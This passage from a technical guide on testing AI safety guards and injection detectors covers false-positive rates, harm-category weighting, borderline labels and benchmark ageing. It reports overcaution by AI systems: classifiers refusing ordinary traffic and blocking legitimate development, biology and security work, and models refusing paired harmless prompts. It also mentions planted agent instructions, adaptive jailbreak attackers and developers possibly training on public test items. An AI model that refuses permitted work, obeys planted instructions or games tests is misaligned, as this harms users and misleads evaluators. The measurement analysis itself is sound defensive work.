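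| Both together | 38.3% | 18.4% | 47.0% | 23.6% |

A developer who tested only on handwritten lookalikes would have concluded that the problem was solved, and one who pooled the two groups would have reported that it had halved. But DeBERTa's users would have noticed almost no change on prompts like those in the public corpora. DistilBERT improved slightly on these prompts, though its results varied too much between training runs to rule out chance. Using 100, 200 or 300 extra prompts instead of 419 made no consistent difference.

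This is good evidence that a suite needs lookalikes from a source the guard's developers didn't use. The researchers never tried extra prompts that resembled the public ones, so training on lookalikes may still be useful.

Even the rate on public prompts depends on which ones the testers collect. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the lookalikes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly-15K. About three-quarters of the prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M. With equal numbers from each corpus, the rate would have been 20% instead of 31.4%. Part of the difference between the corpora comes from how the prompts are written. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the prompts that give the model a role or a scene to imagine, or tell it to run something, and 24.7% of the rest.

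#### Precision when attacks are rare

The study also calculates DeBERTa's precision at three ratios of harmless inputs to attacks. The published figures, in the first row of the table, imply a false-positive rate of about 1.3%, so they apply only if all the harmless inputs are ordinary. The other rows add lookalikes from public corpora, on which DeBERTa has a false-positive rate of 32.8% at the thresholds used for this calculation.

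| Harmless inputs | 90:10 | 99:1 | 999:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary (published) | 0.893 | 0.431 | 0.070 |
| 5% lookalikes | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| All lookalikes | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

With 999 harmless inputs for every harmful one, only seven in 100 flags are correct, even in the easiest case. If one harmless input in 20 concerns security, the figure drops to about three in 100. A help desk for software developers could easily get that many security questions, so its team should estimate their share before relying on the first row.

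### Harmless text that agents read

An item's format can matter as much as its topic. When *PIDS-Bench* wrapped harmless lookalikes in JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, DeBERTa wrongly flagged 72% of them. Guards that screen tool results routinely process JSON.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* measures how much this changes the false-positive rates of fifteen injection detectors. For general text, it uses 7,504 passages from software descriptions, business emails and educational web pages. For agent text, it takes the correct sequences of tool calls from two collections of simulated tasks and runs them with no attacker and no language model. Because there is no attacker, everything the tools return is harmless and nobody has to label it. The two collections are AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel and office work and gave 339 outputs, and τ-bench, which covers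 customer service for a retailer and an airline and gave 1,533. The table shows seven of the detectors.

| Detector | General text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | τ-bench outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 4.8% | 53.6% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% | 17.5% |
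| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

General text made some guardrails look better than they were and others look worse. A buyer who relied on it would choose ProtectAI v2 over Qualifire Sentinel, although ProtectAI v2 stops more than two-thirds of the AgentDojo tasks and Qualifire Sentinel stops about 3%. PIGuard comes from the same research as NotInject, and its developers designed it not to overreact to trigger words. It still gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a tool's message that a password had been updated.

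A detector's rank on one agent collection predicted its rank on the other fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 is perfect agreement). Testers who can't get outputs from their own tools may therefore learn something from another agent's tool outputs, at least about which detectors to avoid. Both collections are simulations with tidy synthetic records, so the exact rates will probably differ on real web pages and long documents.

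The last column is higher than the false-positive rate because one wrong flag can stop a whole task. If a task produces k outputs and the errors are independent, the chance that the detector stops it is:

1 − (1 − FPR)ᵏ

AgentDojo tasks produce 3.5 outputs on average. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flags 30.1% of harmless outputs, so if these errors were independent, it would stop 71% of harmless tasks, close to the measured 69.1%. For an agent that makes 50 tool calls, a false-positive rate of 1% per output would stop 39% of harmless tasks. Tests of agent guards should therefore include complete tasks as well as separate outputs.

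Testers also have to present each item exactly as the product will. Removing the web formatting from software descriptions cut PIGuard's false-positive rate on them from 24.6% to 5.6%. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for a text's source. Its false-positive rate on τ-bench outputs fell from 85.6% with the generic label to 4.4% with the label for tool results. A tester who left out the tool-result label would have recorded the higher rate because of a setup mistake.

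### Rates on live traffic

Few laboratories publish how often their guards interrupt real users. The most detailed figures are for Anthropic's classifiers that block help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that an early prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A revised version from 2025, limited to chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations. A version built the same way, but covering the prototype's wider set of topics, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The 2026 system of Cunningham and colleagues flags 0.05% of traffic, so false alarms can't affect more than that share.

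The table lists these figures alongside rates from test sets. The rows come from different guards with different policies, so they show the range of published numbers but don't rank the systems.

| Harmless material | Guard | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Live traffic, 2026 | Anthropic's newer classifiers | at most 0.05% |
| Live conversations, 2025 | Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers | 0.38 points more refusals |
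| Ordinary text traffic, test sets | PGuard | 3.7% to 5.1% |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | PGuard | 6.1% to 15.4% |
| PHTest | WildGuard | 23.0% |
| Security prompts from public corpora | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 31.4% |
| Agent tool outputs | ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% to 66.9% |

The live rates are low partly because these classifiers cover few topics and lookalikes are rare in general traffic. Anthropic also tuned the thresholds to keep the rates low. For the 2025 version, it let the false alarm rate rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations, but by up to 5 points on OR-Bench. It makes sense to set a strict limit on the kind of harmless item that most users send and a looser one on the kind that is hard to classify correctly. A poorly tuned guard can also do terribly on ordinary traffic, as the prototype did with its 44% rate.

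Readers should also check what a published rate measures. In a two-stage system, a lightweight classifier screens everything and passes suspicious conversations to a better one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can raise more false alarms because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In one version, the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic, while the researchers had set the second stage to flag only 0.1% of WildChat. Anyone who tested only the first stage and counted its flags as refusals would have overestimated how often users are blocked by a factor of about 100.

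A trigger rate also depends on whether it is counted per session or per message. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports Anthropic's statement that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct triggers and false alarms. If every session had 20 messages and each message triggered the safeguards independently, a rate of 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of messages.

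A low average can also hide heavy blocking of a small group. If structural biologists sent 0.05% of all messages and a guard blocked a fifth of them, those blocks would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate. The 2025 classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than on general traffic. In 2026, users of Claude Opus 4.7 complained that its safeguards had blocked ordinary software development, structural biology work and cybersecurity teaching material, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. Testers can't calculate a rate from complaints, but they can use them to decide which hard benign items to collect.

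## Choosing the harmful items

A guard's recall depends on which harmful items the testers collect, just as its false-positive rate depends on which harmless items they collect. Harmful items differ in subject, such as violence, fraud or weapons, and in form (plain requests, disguised requests and planted instructions). The share of each subject and each form in the harmful class affects the reported recall.

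### Crossing subject and form

Testers can separate the effect of subject from the effect of form only if each subject appears in each form. If all the disguised items concern weapons and all the plain ones concern fraud, low recall on the disguised items could come from the disguise or from the subject. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether chat models refuse unsafe requests, avoids this problem. It contains ten plain requests on each of 44 subjects, 440 in all, and 20 rewordings of each request: six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four codes or ciphers and five translations.

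A guard tester can reuse these prompts but should be careful about pooling them. Only 440 of the resulting 9,240 items are plain requests, while 19% are in a code or cipher, such as Morse code. Few users write this way, but a guard that caught 20% of the encoded items and 95% of everything else would have a pooled recall of 81%.

Planted instructions need their own categories because the harm comes from what the agent would do. "Forward this file to the following address," for example, contains nothing violent or fraudulent. Testers can sort such items by outcome, such as leaked data, deleted files or unauthorized payments.

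### Averages over items and over categories

Suppose a guard catches 90% of fraud requests and 50% of self-harm requests. Recall is usually averaged per item, which weights each category by its number of items. A per-category average weights all categories equally.

| Items in the suite | Per-item average | Per-category average |
|---|---|---|
| 300 fraud, 100 self-harm | 80% | 70% |
| 200 fraud, 200 self-harm | 70% | 70% |
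| 100 fraud, 300 self-harm | 60% | 70% |

The per-category average stays the same when the number of items in each category changes, but a small category can make it very imprecise. With 380 fraud items and 20 self-harm items, the per-item average is 88% with a margin of error of about 3 points. The per-category average is 70% with a margin of about 11 points, because each self-harm item counts 19 times as much as a fraud item.

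The per-category average also depends on how the testers draw the categories. If they split fraud into card fraud, investment fraud and tax fraud, and the guard catches 90% of each, the average rises from 70% to 80% even though the guard and the items are the same.

### Four ways to set the shares

A team can include equal numbers of items from each harm category, match how often each harm occurs in real use, give more weight to severe harms, or take whatever is easiest to collect. The table applies these rules to an invented guard that catches 95% of requests for forbidden sexual content, 85% of fraud requests and 50% of weapons requests. The severity row multiplies each category's frequency by 1 for sexual content, 10 for fraud and 1,000 for weapons.

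| Rule | Sexual content | Fraud | Weapons | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 33% | 33% | 33% | 77% |
| Frequency in use | 80% | 19% | 1% | 93% |
| Frequency and severity | 6% | 15% | 79% | 58% |
| Ease of collection | 45% | 50% | 5% | 88% |

A suite with equal numbers of items from each policy category measures how well the guard covers its policy. Weighting the categories by how often they occur estimates what share of harmful messages the guard will catch, and weighting them by severity as well estimates how much harm it will prevent. Testers who assemble a suite from existing datasets end up, by default, weighting categories by how easy the items were to collect, which doesn't answer any question a buyer would ask.

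Xie and colleagues measured the effect of this default by sorting ten earlier datasets into their 44 categories. Fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily represented. Self-harm had only about a third as many items, though the collectors had no evident reason to think it mattered less.

The way testers pick prompts within a category matters too. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks and scored the answers to each one's prompts with all five scoring methods. Scores varied most on HarmEval, whose developers had used a toxicity classifier to select highly toxic prompts. They varied much less on StrongREJECT, whose developers had selected prompts with specific, checkable answers. In a guard test, a toxicity filter would also remove politely worded harmful requests, which may be the ones the guard misses.

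### Equal numbers in SORRY-Bench and AILuminate

Xie and colleagues chose equal numbers of requests for each category because failures in a neglected category can be as serious as failures in a popular one. Many categories had too few usable requests, so they wrote more, and only 26 of the 440 requests are identical to ones in the earlier datasets. Equal numbers also keep any one category from moving the total by more than 2.3 points.

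The March 2025 release, SORRY-Bench (2025), dropped a 45th category, "Impersonation". The stated reasons were that its definition was ambiguous and that most models more or less complied with such requests. Ambiguity is a good reason to drop a category, but the second reason is weaker because removing categories that most models fail makes models look safer.

Giving each category the same number of items is still a policy choice. The dataset's documentation describes the first 24 categories as usually considered more prominent and invites users to leave out subjects they permit, such as legal advice. The other 20 categories hold 200 of the 440 items. A guard that caught 95% of the first group and 20% of the second would have an overall recall of 61%, which would mislead a company that permits most of the subjects in the second group.

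SORRY-Bench has ten items per category, too few to measure a guard's recall on any one category precisely. If a guard catches eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 49% to 94%. The 20 rewordings of each item add items but not new requests, so they narrow this interval less than the same number of new requests would.

AILuminate, a benchmark for chat systems from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons, has fewer categories and many more items in each. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 hazard categories, each with 1,000 prompts in a practice set and another 1,000 in a hidden official set. The prompts in each category represent two kinds of user, neither of them an expert attacker. One asks directly, and the other knows a little about AI safety and offers a misleading excuse. The categories are meant as a minimum standard for all countries,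 except for sexual content and specialized advice, which an operator can leave out if they pose no hazard in its product.

The two benchmarks weight the same harms differently. AILuminate groups nonviolent crimes, including fraud, theft, drug offenses and hacking, into one category that makes up 8.3% of its prompts, while SORRY-Bench has separate categories for fraud and hacking.

Guard testers who borrow AILuminate's prompts also need to relabel them, because Ghosh and colleagues judge the answers rather than the prompts. For example, they fault a chat system's answer to a request for financial advice only if it lacks a disclaimer, so an input guard that lets the request through has made no mistake.

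MLCommons says its safety benchmark is still at version 1.0 and that it has added a separate jailbreak benchmark, released as a version 0.5 draft. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 prompts and 109 tested models across the whole benchmark family. Keeping the two benchmarks separate was worthwhile because, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in standard use, but every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts.

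### Weighting by frequency in use

Equal numbers can't show which failures users will meet most often. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and proposed multiplying each failure rate by how common that kind of request is:

Expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The refusal rates for 20 chat models come from AIR 2024, a safety benchmark, and the shares of requests come from WildChat. The table shows the results for Claude 3 Haiku.

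| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Harmful answers per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by only about 4 points, but harmful answers about sexual content would be almost ten times as frequent. A developer deciding what to fix first would see this in the last column but not in the refusal rates. The same formula works for a guard if its miss rate replaces the model's failure rate.

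Yu and colleagues say their method preserves the ranking of models. It does within a category, where it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but the ranking can change when the categories are added together. In their data, Claude 3 Opus has an average failure rate of 14.9% across the four categories and Llama 3 8B has 17.1%. After weighting, Opus would give about 200 harmful answers per 10,000 requests and Llama about 137, because Llama refuses more requests for sexual content.

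The exact numbers are not very reliable. The models date from 2024, and Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat may not represent other users. They present the results as orders of magnitude, and a tenfold difference probably holds despite these problems.

Weights can also reflect factors unrelated to a system's quality. Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from chatbots' answers to American teenagers about suicide attempts. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that for Claude Sonnet 5, although both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The difference comes from the assumption that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%. Reach matters to a public health official, but a buyer choosing between two guards should leave it out.

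### Separate limits for severe harms

The main objection to frequency weights is that rare, severe harms almost disappear from the score. In the four-category example, sexual content has 86% of the weight and self-harm has less than 1%. If Claude 3 Haiku answered every self-harm request instead of refusing 97.8% of them, its expected total would rise only from 128 to 133 harmful answers per 10,000 requests. Refusing one more of every hundred requests for sexual content would more than offset that increase.

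Yu and colleagues accept that a rare catastrophe can matter more than a common minor harm, and they suggest multiplying by severity as well. Defensible numbers for severity are hard to find. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) label harmful answers with three levels of severity, from minor to severe, but these labels don't establish how many minor harms equal a severe one. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in the review distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

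Severity is hard to measure even in money. For copyright, Yu and colleagues had data on 202 damages awards in American courts, and their plausible range still ran from $345 to $2.9 million. Nobody has comparable records for help with weapons. In the invented three-category example, reducing the severity assigned to weapons from 1,000 to 100 raises the average recall from 58% to 78%, so the result depends largely on an arbitrary number.

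A better approach is to set a separate limit on the miss rate for each severe category and weight only the remaining categories by frequency. For example, a team might require a guard to miss no more than 2% of weapons requests, so that good results on common harms can't make up for a failure on weapons.

AILuminate comes close to this by publishing a grade for each hazard alongside the overall grade. Both grades compare a system's rate of rule-breaking answers with that of a reference system. Suppose the reference breaks the rules in 1% of answers in every category, while another system breaks them in 5% of answers about weapons and in no other category. The second system's overall rate is 0.42%, less than half the reference's, so its overall grade is "Very Good" even though its weapons grade is "Poor".

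Setting a separate limit on misses for each severe category requires enough items in each one. A guard must catch all of about 150 items to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 2%. Catching ten out of ten shows only that the miss rate is probably below 26%. Each additional limit also makes a good guard more likely to fail by bad luck. If each of 12 independent checks wrongly fails a good guard 5% of the time, the guard has a 46% chance of failing at least one. Strict limits are therefore best reserved for the few categories where a miss could be disastrous.

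### When one category steers the total

When one category is much larger than the others, it can strongly affect a guard's measured recall. HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 harmful requests, includes 100 about copyright. A guard whose policy doesn't cover copyright would let those through, so its recall couldn't exceed 75% even if it caught everything else.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) shows that this category also makes the total unstable. Zhang collected six chat models' answers to the 400 requests and had one language model judge whether each answer was harmful. Zhang gave the judge its instructions in 12 wordings, all with the same definition of harm. The table gives the average share of answers judged harmful and the gap between the highest and lowest shares across the wordings. The last column is that gap multiplied by the category's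 share of the items.

| Category | Items | Judged harmful | Gap between wordings | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 points | 9.9 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
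| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 | 0.1 |

The copyright category can move the total by almost 10 points, and the other six categories together by less than 3. Zhang suggests that the answers are open to interpretation, for example when a model paraphrases a protected text. The study had no human labels, so it doesn't show which wording is right.

The share judged harmful is about 9.4% when averaged over items and 7.1% when averaged over categories. Averaging over categories reduces copyright's weight from one-quarter to one-seventh, but its gap still makes a difference of 5.7 points. Testers should report such a category separately, or settle its labels before including it in a total.

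Other subjects may cause similar problems. In an analysis they call exploratory, Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that different benchmarks ranked 13 models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. If the finding holds up, results from a suite with many privacy and hate items will be a poorer guide to how a guard would do on another test.

### Harmless partners

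A guard can get high recall by reacting to the subject alone. If the harmful items concern explosives and robbery while the harmless ones concern cooking and travel, a guard that only recognizes the subject will classify every item correctly. Pairing each harmful item with a harmless one on the same subject prevents this. JailbreakBench and FORTRESS, both built to test chat models, use such pairs.

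Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) published 500 attack prompts on weapons, political violence and crime in *FORTRESS*, each paired with a harmless prompt written by the same expert. One attack prompt asks for a modern version of a famous 1950 robbery, including how the robbers get past today's security systems. The harmless prompt asks for an account of the original robbery. A guard that flags both is probably reacting to the subject rather than the harm.

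Pairing harmful and harmless items gives both classes the same mix of subjects, but some subjects can still have many more items than others. FORTRESS has between 9 and 87 attack prompts per subject, and a model's score on illegal weapons, the smallest subject, depends on nine prompts.

Pairing also doesn't control for form. The robbery attack has 51 words and its partner has 20, so a rule that flagged anything over 30 words would get that pair right. To control for both, testers can write four versions of each request: harmful and plain, harmful and disguised, harmless and plain, and harmless and disguised. A guard that flags all encoded text would then catch every encoded attack but wrongly flag every encoded harmless request.

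The results should include the number of pairs in which the guard judged both items correctly, as well as the separate rates for attacks and partners. A guard that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 30% of the partners could have judged both items correctly in anywhere from 60% to 70% of the pairs, and the exact figure can't be worked out from the two rates alone.

Among the models Knight and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score on the attacks, 14.1 out of 100, but it refused 21.8% of the harmless items paired with them. DeepSeek-R1 refused only 0.6% of the harmless items but had a risk score of 78.1. Testing only the attacks would not have revealed that Claude also refused harmless items.

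The current leaderboard, Scale AI's *Fortress*, partly undoes this check. Some providers run a filter that blocks a prompt before the model can answer. A blocked attack gets a risk score of 0, but a blocked harmless prompt doesn't count as a refusal, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on both measures. A guard test that uses pairs needs to count blocks on both the harmful and the harmless prompts.

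### How attack items age

Attack items tend to become easier after publication because developers can train on them or add specific defenses. Young found that several guards caught far fewer new harmful prompts than public ones, which fits this pattern. The catalog that lists XSTest as saturated also lists two older sets of harmful requests as saturated, Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* and *SORRY-Bench*.

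Testers use the same set of harmful requests in different forms, which changes how hard the items are. The HarmBench results in the catalog come from sending each request directly, whereas the original evaluation applied 16 attack methods to the requests. A guard's reported recall on "HarmBench" could come from either kind of test.

New attacks can also be unusually hard for the systems that testers probed while writing them. Knight and colleagues' experts wrote their prompts in March and April 2025 while probing models from several companies. They split this work roughly evenly among the companies so that no company's models would be at a special disadvantage. The median risk score was 44.4 among the 26 models in the original study and is about 20 among the 96 entries on the current leaderboard. The lower median may reflect better safeguards in newer models, but developers may also have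 learned from the public prompts, and blocked attacks now count as safe.

A private set can help to separate these explanations. About half of the leaderboard's 1,010 attack prompts are private. If Scale AI scored both halves in the same way, the published averages imply that four models released before the public set (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1) did 2 to 7 points better on the private prompts than on the public ones. A newer model that scored the same on both halves would therefore be doing unusually well on the public prompts, possibly because its developer had trained it on them.

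AILuminate makes the comparison simpler because MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool, so they should be equally difficult apart from chance. If a system does much better on the practice set than on the official set, its developer has probably tuned it to the practice prompts. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set to check for such tuning.

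Even a fresh, private set can understate what a determined attacker could do, because its attacks don't adapt to the guard. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study by the testing company PRISM Eval, in which an automated tool adjusted its prompts to the system it was attacking and raised its success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Methods that worked on one system often worked less well on others. To measure how well a guard resists such an attacker, testers need to develop some attacks against that guard and report the results separately.

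## Labelling and scoring borderline items

The example suite of 5,000 items contains 300 borderline items, which have no agreed label, unlike the hard benign items. Giving each borderline item a firm label can change which of two guards ranks first, even though neither guard's behavior has changed.

### Three reasons for a disputed label

Sometimes the policy doesn't settle how to label an item, or two products have different policies. "Which red wine goes with roast lamb?" is a normal question for a restaurant's chatbot, but a homework helper for ten-year-olds may refuse to discuss alcohol. Ding and colleagues note that X allows adult content made with consent if the poster labels it, while some Reddit communities accept only posts suitable for a general audience.

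In other cases the policy is clear, but the item leaves out a fact that the policy depends on. "How do I reset the password on this laptop?" is harmless if the laptop belongs to the user, but neither a guard nor an annotator can tell from the question alone whether it does.

Careful annotators can also disagree when they have the same policy and all the facts. Under a rule against insults, one annotator may read "Write a roast of my brother for his birthday" as affectionate and another as a request for abuse.

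These disputes can greatly change scores. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison of scoring methods, one benchmark's own method counted 97% of the answers to its prompts as unsafe, while a method that requires specific harmful details counted about 12%. Across the study, the prompts the methods disagreed on most included questions about how data breaches expose private information and hypothetical questions about privacy violations. Some methods penalized any substantive explanation, while others penalized only usable detail.

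Testers can find out why an item is borderline by giving annotators the written policy and two extra options, "the policy doesn't decide this" and "I need to know more". If annotators choose the first, someone should write a rule. If they choose the second, testers can add the missing fact and turn one disputed item into two clear ones, such as a request about a laptop the user owns and the same request about a laptop the user found on a train. If annotators still disagree after that, more information won't help.

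### How the label can decide the ranking

Suppose the guard in the example suite has a strict and a lenient version. Both give the same verdicts on the 4,700 clear items. Each catches 965 harmful items, misses 235 and wrongly flags 90 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.856 on the clear items. On the 300 borderline items, the strict version flags 240 (80%) and the lenient version flags 60 (20%).

| Treatment of the 300 borderline items | Strict version's F1 | Lenient version's F1 |
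|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| All labeled harmful | 0.862 | 0.784 |
| All labeled harmless | 0.774 | 0.834 |

The strict version leads by almost 8 points if the testers label the disputed items harmful, and the lenient version leads by 6 if they label them harmless. The ranking depends entirely on the label policy, although these items make up only 6% of the suite.

Labeling some borderline items harmful and others benign can still favor one version. If the guards' flags have no relation to the labels, the strict version has the higher F1 once testers label more than about 41% of the borderline items harmful. With an even split, the strict version would lead on F1, 0.820 to 0.807, and the two would tie on accuracy.

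### Leaving items out or forcing a label

The simplest way to handle disputed items is to leave them out, which protects a guard from losing points for a defensible verdict. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for guards that screen images, reviewers could reject an item if it was "too ambiguous for a reliable benchmark item" or for other reasons, such as a wrong label. They accepted 95% of the labels.

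A test that leaves out borderline items contains no evidence about requests on which products differ. Leaving them out also lets developers improve their scores, because a developer who looks at a guard's mistakes before deciding which items are ambiguous can remove many of those mistakes. Testers should therefore settle the list of borderline items before they run any guard.

Forcing a majority label keeps every item and works with all the usual scores. It is reasonable when most annotators agree and the rest were probably careless, but in close calls the label depends heavily on who was on the panel. If 55% of all qualified annotators would call an item harmful, a panel of three has a 57% chance of producing that label, and two such panels would give opposite labels 49% of the time, though the published dataset would show a firm label either way.

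### A third label

Annotators can instead mark an item as uncertain. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of conversations for training and testing guards, let annotators choose "Needs Caution" for ambiguous cases. Each item had at least three annotations, and annotators agreed about 74% of the time. The third label records that an item was doubtful, so a cautious product can block it and a permissive one can allow it.

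Most guards still return only "safe" or "unsafe", so testers have to decide how to score items with the third label, "ambiguous". According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), the evaluation of the first Aegis dataset always counted ambiguous items as unsafe, even though its developers had trained one of their three guards to treat them as safe. That guard would lose points for working as intended. The experiments on Aegis 2.0 instead counted ambiguous items as safe. A guard's scores on the two datasets are therefore not comparable, even though the names suggest that one updates the other.

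Annotators can also use a third label to avoid difficult decisions. Asking them for a reason helps, because testers can act on "I need to know more" but not on "not sure".

### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose readings

Qwen3Guard builds the third label, "controversial", into the guard. It blocks these items in strict mode and allows them in loose mode. The table shows F1 scores from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* for the largest version (8 billion parameters) on English prompts.

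| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The two modes have almost the same average, but on individual test sets they differ by up to 15 points in either direction. The gap is larger on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, where the average F1 over 30 less widely covered languages is 83.9 in strict mode and 43.9 in loose mode. On English responses, the modes differ by at most 6.3 points. The Qwen Team suggests that some datasets treat a doubtful prompt as acceptable because the main model may still answer it safely, while others treat it as one the guard should stop at the start.

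The Qwen Team attributes the reversal between test sets to their different safety policies. These probably explain part of it, but a difference in the share of harmful items could cause a reversal by itself. For example, a hypothetical guard might catch 95% of harmful items and wrongly flag 6% of harmless ones in strict mode, compared with 85% and 2% in loose mode. If 7% of items are harmful, roughly as in ToxicChat, its F1 is 0.69 in strict mode and 0.80 in loose mode. With the same policy and error rates but 65% harmful items, roughly as in Aegis, its F1 is 0.96 in strict mode and 0.91 in loose mode.

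But on Aegis, the drop in loose mode is too large for that explanation. If the guard's precision is at least 90%, an F1 of 76.0 means it catches only 61% to 66% of the items labeled harmful. It must label many of the others controversial or safe, which is consistent with Aegis counting ambiguous items as unsafe. The gap between the modes is much smaller on Aegis 2.0, which counts such items as safe, although the two datasets also contain different prompts.

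The published average for this version of Qwen3Guard is 90.0 because the Qwen Team counted the better mode's score on each test set. An operator could match this only by knowing in advance which mode suits each test set's labels. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen, a competing guard that the Qwen Team tested in a single setting.

Other developers can make the opposite choice. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents two guards from Astroware AI, compares them with Qwen3Guard only in strict mode. On ToxicChat, the smaller HaloGuard's F1 of 83.5 is almost 15 points above Qwen3Guard's strict score but less than 1 point above its loose score. A fair comparison would use one mode for every test set or report both.

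The Qwen Team used disagreement between models to assign the middle label, "controversial". They split the training data into two halves and trained two models on each half, with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one flagged items more readily than the other. They then ran each pair on the half it hadn't been trained on and labelled an item controversial if the two verdicts conflicted. The label therefore identifies items near a model's decision boundary. Many of these will divide people as well, but some may be clear to people and only hard for the models to classify.

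### Keeping the spread of votes

If three of five annotators call an item harmful, testers can record 0.6 instead of rounding it up to "harmful". A guard that flags the item then earns 0.6 of a point for accuracy, and one that passes it earns 0.4. Testers can also compare a guard's predicted probability of harm with the share of annotators who voted "harmful". Fractional labels keep more information than majority labels, but even the best guard can't score 100%, so testers need to report the highest achievable score too.

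The spread of votes on an item is also a rough estimate. If three of five annotators label an item "harmful", the 95% interval for the share of all annotators who would do the same runs from 23% to 88%. Annotators drawn from one country or profession may agree with one another and still differ from the product's users.

Asking annotators to choose a single label can also hide which labels they would accept. Suppose four of ten annotators consider only "harmless" reasonable, while the other six would accept either label. If those six choose "harmful" to be cautious, the vote is 6 to 4 for "harmful", although all ten accept "harmless" and only six accept "harmful". Testers can avoid this by letting annotators select every label they consider reasonable, or by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option.

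Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The usual method, which picks the judge that best matches a single label per item, selected one that performed 34% worse than the judge they selected by allowing for several reasonable labels. Guards do a similar job, so the same mistake is likely in guard tests, though the size of the loss will vary.

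### One label for each policy

When products have different rules, testers can write down each product's rules as a policy and label every item under each policy. The wine question then has two clear labels, "harmless" for the restaurant and "harmful" for the homework helper, and a guard that can take a policy as input should change its verdict to match. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applies this idea to images, using five policies with different categories. It also tests guards on policies they weren't trained on.

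Labelling items against a specific policy is the best treatment for a buyer who has a written one, but it takes a lot of work because every policy needs its own labels and real policies contain exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,000 policies for 1,000 conversations, with 61,699 rules in total. In one conversation about a named person's social media posts, the user mentions location data, which triggers a rule requiring written consent. An answer that was acceptable under the basic rule then becomes a violation.

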